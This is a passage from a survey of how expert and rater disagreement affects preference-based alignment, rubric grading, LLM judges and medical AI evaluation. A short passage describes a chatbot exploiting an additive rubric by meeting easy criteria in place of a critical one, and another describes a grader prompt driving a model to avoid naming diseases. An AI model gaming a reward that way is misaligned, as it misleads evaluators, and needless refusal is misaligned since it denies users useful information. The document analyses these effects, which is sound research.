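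*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the chatbot respond differently to different groups. A group's distortion is the benefit its members would have received from the best fixed mix of responses for them, divided by the benefit they actually receive. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix. This means the worst-served group got about 93% of the achievable benefit instead of 78%.

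Their guarantee is weaker when raters are more consistent. If raters choose the better response only 73% of the time even when the difference in value is as large as possible, distortion approaches at most 1.08 as data accumulate. If they choose it 99% of the time, that bound rises to 2.34. This is because we can tell that two responses are close in value when a rater wavers between them, but we can't tell how much better one is if the rater always chooses it.

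The methods need different information from raters, as the table shows.

| Method | Labels | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | Comparisons by many raters, ideally several per pair | Two quality thresholds per response, to fix the scale |
| Diffusion | Numerical ratings, with several per response to test the predicted shape | None |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Enough comparisons from every group | Each rater's group, or several comparisons per rater to infer it |
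| Different responses for each group | One comparison per person | Group membership, in training and in use |

Both group methods have difficulty with small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs worse when some groups supply much less data than others, and reduces the problem by using what the groups' preferences have in common. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, the error bound for a group depends on how many of the sampled users belong to it.

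These objectives make sense when the people receiving the answers want different things, but they are harder to justify when experts disagree about a fact. A hospital would not want to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group of radiologists if that group were wrong about what a fracture looks like.

### Whether the disagreement is worth keeping

All these methods assume that disagreement reflects something stable about the raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often does not. They draw on survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

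The same rater sometimes gives different scores to very similar material. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of pairs of similar items scored by the same rater differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

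Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that a rater who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters partly selects for strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces better reward models.

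Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Hidden Consensus*, that aggregation throws away valid answers. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A comparison forces raters to choose between these answers. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the top response would discard the other acceptable ones.

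The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgement were an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, at least two responses would win a majority for about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore shows that people accept more than one answer when the format allows it, but not that they agree on which ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some who accepted a losing response on language use at work said it explained the tension between national identity and company practice.

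The two studies address different questions, so both can be right. Suppose 70% of raters choose response A and 30% choose B. This could mean that 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B, or that every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A each time. If the raters compare the same pair again, everyone repeats their choice in the first case, but only 58% do in the second. A model of individual raters, like those described earlier, could learn the first pattern but not the second. A developer can therefore tell the two cases apart by asking the same raters to label some pairs twice.

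Asking raters to label the same items again does not catch every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is perfectly consistent, and so is one who always takes it to mean "supportive". These raters disagree because the instructions are vague, and rewriting the instructions would help more than modelling the raters as two groups.

Reading behaviour may offer a cheaper clue to whether a preference is reliable. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read, and recorded how they compared 1,000 pairs of responses. Annotators who reread a response tended to agree more with others, while long reading times and paths were associated with lower agreement. Hard pairs may cause both slow reading and disagreement, so slow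 reading does not show that a preference is unreliable.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

A rubric can help identify why raters disagree. If two physicians prefer different replies, their labels for each criterion may show that they differ only on whether one reply "asks about other symptoms". The developer can then clarify that criterion. But experts can agree on whether each reply meets every criterion and still disagree about how much each criterion should count.

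Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and the rubric has two criteria. The first expert weights them 3 and 2, and the second weights them 2 and 3.

| Reply | Gives the correct dose | Says when to see a doctor | Score with the first expert's weights | Score with the second expert's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | not met | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | not met | met | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The experts label every criterion identically but rank the replies in opposite orders. Clearer definitions would not help, because the experts already agree on what each criterion means and which reply meets it. The physicians who tagged values in clinical dilemmas may have been in a similar position, since they seemed to agree more about which values were at stake than about what to do.

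Weights matter only when each reply meets a criterion the other misses, so someone has to set priorities. A reply that meets both criteria beats either of these two replies under any positive weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists several sources of weights, including the people who write the rubric, correlations among the criteria, and preference data. Learning the weights from preference data brings back the original problem. If half the raters share the first expert's priorities and half share the second's, the pooled data favour equal weights and the two replies tie.

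Equal weights are not neutral either. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria also distort scores, because they reward the same property several times. When all criteria have equal weight, an expert can triple the influence of a favourite requirement by splitting it into three criteria.

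A chatbot can learn to exploit a rubric that adds up points across criteria. Suppose one critical criterion is worth 5 points and three easy ones are worth 2 each. A response that meets only the easy criteria scores 6/11, while one that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/11. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how training rewards responses that make up for missed criteria by meeting others. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if a response meets all of them. Meeting some criteria in a group then can't make up for missing others, but a dispute over a single criterion can decide the credit for the whole group.

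### When a disputed criterion loses weight

The two kinds of dispute can also interact. Suppose a developer scores each criterion by the share of experts who say it is met, rather than as "met" or "not met". On a clear criterion, a good reply gets 1 and a poor one gets 0. On a disputed criterion, the good reply might get 0.6 and the poor one 0.4. If both criteria have equal weight, the disputed one separates the replies by only a fifth as much. Experts may consider it just as important, but their disagreement about whether it is met reduces its effect on the ranking.

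*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* identifies a similar effect when language models do the grading. A judge can separate good from poor responses more widely on some criteria than on others, so equally weighted criteria contribute unequally to the reward. The paper also notes that judges' probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so it may be hard to tell from them which criteria are in dispute.

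In *Autorubric* (2026), two language-model judges checked reports by three research systems against 931 criteria and differed on 21% of the 2,793 judgements. Kappa was 0.48 for the least important criteria, 0.57 for the middle group and 0.53 for the most important. The same judge was the more lenient one in 75% of the disagreements. Among the HealthBench physicians, by contrast, individual strictness explained very little of the disagreement. Developers who use two language-model judges to estimate how often experts would disagree may therefore mainly measure a difference in leniency.

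*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes ignoring responses on which judges differ too much. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by the largest possible gap. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 5 give 3/4, or 0.75. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the response receives the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The chatbot learns only from responses whose rewards are above or below average, so it learns nothing from the disputed one. This avoids basing a reward on a score that neither judge gave, but the chatbot gets no guidance on the kinds of answer that divide judges.

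### Putting priorities in a fixed order

Developers can avoid numerical weights by ranking the criteria. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) compares two responses to a legal question on four criteria, in order: whether each response is right to attempt an answer or decline, faithfulness to the supplied documents, legal correctness, and completeness. The first criterion on which the responses differ decides the preference. If the documents do not contain the answer, only the first criterion applies, and a response that declines to answer wins.

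This rule makes the priorities easy to inspect, but experts can still dispute their order. The rule ranks an answer that the documents fully support above one they support only in part, even if the first is legally wrong and the second is right. A lawyer who cares most about the correct result would reverse that ranking.

Franzone and colleagues used a language model to label the answers and checked its labels against those of three other models. When they rebuilt the preferences from the other models' labels, 91.7% matched the original preferences and 1.2% reversed. They used the same order of criteria for all four sets of preferences, so the agreement shows that the labels are fairly stable but doesn't show that lawyers would accept the order.

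To test the order, or any set of weights, a developer can ask each expert for their priorities separately from their criterion labels and recompute the rankings. In the medicine example, the two replies would change places depending on whose priorities count. A third reply, with both the correct dose and the advice on when to see a doctor, would come first for both experts.

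## Evaluating models and escalating cases when experts differ

Developers test a finished model by comparing its answers with reference labels, and experts can dispute those labels just as they dispute training labels. A test score therefore depends on both the model and who supplied the reference labels.

Chen, Mermel and Liu estimate that when labels are only 70% reproducible, a model's measured concordance with them can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Simple arithmetic gives the same range. Suppose a model agrees with one radiologist on 70 of 100 yes-or-no X-ray readings, and a second radiologist disagrees with the first on 30. If those are the same 30 the model and the first radiologist disagree on, the model agrees with the second on all 100. If they are all among the 70 matches, the model agrees with the second on only 40. If they are unrelated to the model's answers, the model agrees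 with the second on about 58.

### How much the reference changes a score

The effect can be much smaller than this range suggests. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, used a language model to extract 24 variables from Dutch radiology reports, such as whether the report mentions an infarct. Two trained medical students independently annotated 100 of the reports, then reached a consensus in consultation with a neuroradiologist. The model usually scored higher against the consensus than against the annotations of one student, chosen at random for each report, but most of the differences were modest.

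A short calculation shows why the consensus tends to give the higher score. If a share $s$ of experts chooses the majority label on a yes-or-no item, and the model gives that label with probability $q$, the model matches a randomly chosen expert with probability

$$qs + (1-q)(1-s)$$

With $q = 0.8$, the model scores 80% against the majority. It scores 77% against a random expert if 95% of experts agree, but only 60% if two-thirds do. The students mostly agreed closely, with kappas above 0.9 for most of the brain atrophy scores, so we would expect a small gap between these scores. But the students were reading text, and experts who judge the scans themselves would probably disagree more.

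Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that the choice of reference labels could change a study's conclusion. They used 50 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative archive, the source of the knee data in the first section. Fifty-one high-school students judged whether each knee had arthritis, once alone and once with advice from a model. Measured against the archive's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees called 23 of the X-rays indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain also lost statistical significance when the researchers counted all the indeterminate knees as healthy, or all as arthritic.

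The model had learned from the same archive's labels, so if the archive's readers missed mild arthritis, the model would learn to miss it too. Students would then be marked right for following the model and wrong for spotting the arthritis. The panel judged five of the 25 "healthy" knees clearly arthritic and none of the 25 "arthritic" ones healthy, which fits this explanation. But the panel also graded more severely on average, and its members agreed poorly before discussion, with a kappa of 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. The study shows that the benefit of the advice depends on the reference, but not that the panel's reference is correct.

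### Separate scores for agreed and disputed cases

A single average can hide a large difference in skill. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present, a coin flip always matches one of them. More generally, if a share $p$ of experts chooses the majority label, another typical expert matches it with probability $p$, while a coin flip matches it half the time. The expert's advantage is 40 percentage points when $p$ is 0.9 and only 10 when $p$ is 0.6.

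The test used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others took the test alongside several AI models. For an enlarged heart, the three radiologists who took the test had an average F1 score of 0.68 overall, close to the 0.66 of Google's Gemini 3, but they led by 0.35 on X-rays where the reference panel was unanimous. For tubes and other medical devices, their F1 was 0.98 on unanimous cases and 0.72 on cases that had split the panel three to two. The models scored higher than the radiologists on the split cases, at about 0.76, but the reference labels were least reliable there.

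Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. This requires several independent labels per case. They argue that a tie-breaking adjudicator's label is just one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen the other side.

Reporting only the cases on which experts agree would also be misleading, because those are often the easy ones. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two people judged whether an AI companion's new observations about itself added anything to those already stored. An AI judge's estimated miss rate was 4.9% on the 58 pairs of observations where they agreed. On all 100 pairs, it was 25.0% measured against one person's labels and 13.3% against the other's.

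### Scoring against several experts

A developer can accept any answer that enough experts gave instead of choosing one reference. Ke and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches at least two of an item's five labels. This works reasonably well for their task with 31 categories. But when annotators split three to two on a yes-or-no question, both answers count as correct, so the model cannot be marked wrong on the most disputed items.

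A leave-one-out comparison is stricter because neither the model nor the expert it is compared with helps set the reference. The developer removes one expert's labels, measures how well that expert and the model each match the remaining experts, and repeats this for every expert. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) planned such a comparison with three dermatologists per case. The researchers had to reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses from the public data, and could do so for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the rest, which unintentionally made the test set harder. Dataset developers could prevent this by publishing each expert's labels separately.

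Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, asks how often a model would agree with a qualified reader who has not yet seen the cases. Five readers marked cell nuclei on breast cancer slides, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. A separate AI system agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time in both rounds. The rate stayed the same because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but in 19.6% of the paired judgements a reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the system. Estimates of the agreement rate with a future reader ranged from 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the assumptions about how readers and cases vary. Olayinka recommends reporting how much the estimate depends on these assumptions along with the score, and describing the readers and how the cases were selected.

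*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for evaluating AI systems that diagnose skin conditions, where each dermatologist may list several possible diagnoses. The method uses a statistical model to estimate how plausible each condition is, given all the lists, and scores the AI system against the whole range of plausible labels. The usual procedure merges the lists into a single condition that is treated as correct. If the lists make eczema 70% plausible and psoriasis 30%, a system that answers "eczema" scores 0.7 on average instead of 1, and one that answers "psoriasis" scores 0.3 instead of 0. The spread of scores across plausible labels shows how uncertain the result is.

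*Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, Warwick Business School's summary of a talk on this work, says that ignoring the uncertainty makes performance estimates too optimistic. This is probably because, under the earlier formula, a good system usually gives the majority answer and gets full credit for it even when many experts disagree. But the method needs an assumption about how reliable the dermatologists are. A 2–1 split looks like real ambiguity if we assume that they rarely make mistakes, but it may be one person's slip if we assume that they often do.

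### Human agreement as a standard for AI graders

Language models now grade many of the tests that experts used to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas note that agreement on HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and the AI grader. Matching the agreement between physicians is a reasonable minimum for a grader, since no grader can agree with two physicians who contradict each other. A grader that meets this minimum can still fail seriously, though developers sometimes conclude from the match that it is good enough.

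Suppose physicians all agree on 600 of 1,000 replies and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 400. Two random physicians will agree on all 600 clear replies and, on average, 58% of the disputed ones, or 832 in total. An AI grader that always sides with the majority on disputed replies will match a random physician on an average of 280 of those 400, so it can misgrade 48 of the clear replies and still reach 832. Those 48 could include every reply that recommends a dangerous dose. A grader that made no mistakes on the clear replies would reach 880, so human agreement is not an upper limit.

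Real graders do miss one kind of error much more often than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges rated a medical consultation note lower after a single error was introduced. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, where 0.5 is chance, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the instructions and having judges vote did not produce usable detection of missing facts. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

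Physicians may not share this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A bias that physicians and the grader share is harder to find. If an AI grader learned from dermatologists' labels that miss redness on dark skin, it would agree well with those dermatologists, and their shared mistakes would count as successes in the agreement rate.

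Replacing many physicians with one AI grader also changes the effect of leniency. The 186 HealthBench physicians typically differ in leniency by 7 points. If they had equal workloads, these differences would mostly cancel out and shift the overall pass rate by about half a point. A single grader whose leniency differed by the typical amount would shift it by the full 7 points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter of two AI graders for its main results, partly because that grader's lower pass rate makes the scores conservative. The choice is defensible, but agreement with physicians did not require it.

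The same benchmark shows that physicians' performance can also be a poor target. Physicians answered 285 of its cases, and other physicians judged that their answers met 34% of the rubric criteria. The strict grader judged that eleven AI models met 40% to 52%. The models probably gained from writing longer answers that touched on more of the 30 criteria for each case, so the result does not show that they would treat patients better than physicians.

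### What a written rubric can fix

A written rubric can make graders agree more. Fox and colleagues had pairs of language models grade how serious it would be to leave a given fact out of a clinical note. Kappa was 0.18 for the pair without a rubric and 0.66 for the pair with one. But the rubric may not account for the whole increase, because the first pair were two generations of the same model family grading 171 facts, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683.

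Both models also graded more severely with the rubric than either did without it. A hospital that counted "critical" omissions would therefore find more of them after adopting the rubric, even if the notes had not changed. Two clinicians who graded 32 findings with the rubric matched the existing grades exactly on 25 and were never more than one grade away. This is good evidence that people can apply the rubric consistently. It does not show that the rubric sets the right threshold for "critical", because the clinicians were using the same threshold.

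Graders can also agree on every criterion and miss an error that no criterion covers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted medical errors into otherwise unchanged replies and found that rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose barely changed the score. In a separate controlled test, criteria that name specific facts contributed most to the rubrics' ability to tell correct replies from wrong ones. On the hardest errors, removing those criteria lowered this ability from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

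Experts did not always agree on which inserted errors mattered. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed 117 pairs of replies, with two reviewers per pair. They agreed 69.2% of the time on whether the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Since 80.3% of their judgements were "yes", chance alone would produce about 68% agreement, so the kappa is close to zero. Farrow and colleagues report that the disagreement was concentrated in four of the 13 types of error. A rubric that deducts points for "clinically significant errors" would leave graders to decide for themselves which errors count.

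### What an overseer can do with a disputed case

An overseer should first check whether a dispute affects what happens next. In the earlier mole example, the two experts' labels led to cancer risk estimates of 95% and 27%, on either side of the clinic's 70% threshold for a biopsy. If the second estimate had been 75%, both labels would have led to a biopsy, and nobody would have needed to settle the dispute that day. When a dispute does affect the next step, the experts' reasons help determine the remedy.

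| What the experts' reasons reveal | Possible action | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| They need a missing fact, such as a patient's weight | Get the fact and ask them again | It may not be available in time |
| They use different definitions | Revise the definition and relabel earlier cases | Someone has to choose the definition |
| One may have missed something or hold an unusual view | Ask another expert | The extra opinion settles little if the profession is divided |
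| The evidence is too weak for a safe answer | Have the model abstain and pass the case to a person | The person may face the same dispute |
| Both views are defensible | Record both, with the reasons | Whoever acts on them still has to choose |

Missing information is worth checking for early because it was the clearest source of avoidable disagreement in HealthBench. The most familiar remedy is to ask a third expert, but if the profession is evenly divided, that expert is equally likely to agree with either of the first two, and the record will still show a 2–1 decision. Two or three more opinions would help show whether the profession is divided.

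Abstaining can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, including 10 of the 20 most disputed. If it abstains on those 20, its accuracy on the rest is 87.5% (70 of 80), although the model hasn't changed. Developers should therefore report how many cases the model handed over and what happened to them.

A model can also give a short list of answers instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labeled examples to decide how long the list must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) found that the lists miss this rate if developers set their length using labels chosen by vote. On disputed skin conditions, lists meant to include the experts' answers 72% of the time fell short by 10% on average. Drawing several plausible labels for each example, instead of using only the winner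 of the vote, brought the lists up to the intended rate and made them reflect the minority's diagnoses as well.

### Predicting which cases experts will dispute

These remedies need someone to notice the dispute, but most cases in practice get only one expert's opinion. A model that predicts disagreement could send the right cases for a second one. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye disease caused by diabetes. For each photograph, they calculated the probability that two grades drawn at random from those it had received would differ:

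$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

where $p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. Two doctors who choose one grade and a third who chooses another give a $U$ of 0.44.

Raghu and colleagues trained some models to predict disagreement between doctors directly, and others to predict the spread of the doctors' grades, from which the disagreement was then calculated. The second approach can go wrong when doctors know things that the photograph doesn't show. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to call one diseased and the other healthy. A model given only the photographs would predict a 50–50 split for each patient, which implies the greatest possible disagreement, even though the doctors agree about both. A model trained directly on disagreement would learn to predict none.

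The direct models scored 0.78 at ranking disputed photographs above agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance, and the best indirect model scored 0.77. For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas reached only 0.58, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. They suggest that disputes are easier to predict when experts grade standard images on a fixed scale. Their score rose to 0.69 when they used the share of physicians who had passed the reply, because physicians mostly split on replies of middling quality. But that share is known only after physicians have graded the reply, which is too late to decide who should grade it.

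To estimate what these scores mean for escalation, we assume that experts would dispute 20% of cases and that the predictor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for disputed and agreed cases.

| | Score of 0.78 | Score of 0.58 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes found by escalating 20% of cases | 48% | 27% | 20% |
| Cases to escalate to find 90% of disputes | 64% | 85% | 90% |

The retinal predictor would save a useful amount of work, but it would miss about half the disputes if second opinions were available for only a fifth of patients. The HealthBench predictor would do little better than choosing cases at random. An overseer who relies on either predictor should also send a random sample of the remaining cases to a second expert, so that they can estimate how many disputes the predictor misses.

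### Disputes over written rules for model behaviour

Some disputes are about what a model is supposed to do, which developers of language models set out in documents called constitutions or model specifications. Suppose the model is supposed to give useful health information but not diagnose under such a document. A user describes a painful, blistering rash on one side of the body, and the model replies that this pattern is typical of shingles. Two reviewers disagree about whether the reply is information or a diagnosis.

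The reviewers disagree about what "diagnose" means and may agree completely about the medicine, so asking a third doctor would not settle the matter. The decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the rule, usually the developer. Medical experts can still inform that decision. For example, a dermatologist can estimate how often such a rash turns out to be something else, which helps to show the downsides for users of a strict or a lenient reading.

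If the developer doesn't choose an interpretation, an AI grader's interpretation applies by default. One sentence in the grader's prompt might lead it to treat every named disease as a diagnosis, and the model would then learn to avoid naming diseases. No one would have chosen that policy, and the developer couldn't tell from the consistent grades that reviewers disagree about it.

The developer also has an interest in the outcome. Suppose reviewers find 50 clear violations in 1,000 replies and disagree about another 100. The violation rate is 5% under the lenient interpretation and 15% under the strict one. A developer who chooses the interpretation after seeing these figures will struggle to convince outsiders that the choice was neutral. Publishing both figures would be more credible, as would having people who are not accountable for the score choose the interpretation before the test.

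Once someone has decided, the developer can add the shingles reply to the rule as an example, date the new version and relabel earlier replies. New reviewers can then apply the revised rule to replies that nobody has discussed. If they agree, the wording is probably clear, but as with the severity rubric, their agreement would not show that the rule is good. Reviewers can only apply the rule, so patients and doctors who object to it need a separate way to challenge it.

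Better wording will not help when two clear rules conflict. When an adult asks how to fast for two weeks, a rule to respect users' choices and a rule to prevent serious harm may call for different responses. Reviewers can agree on what both rules mean and still disagree about which should take priority, like the two experts who weighted the medicine rubric differently. The developer then has to state which rule takes priority and when.
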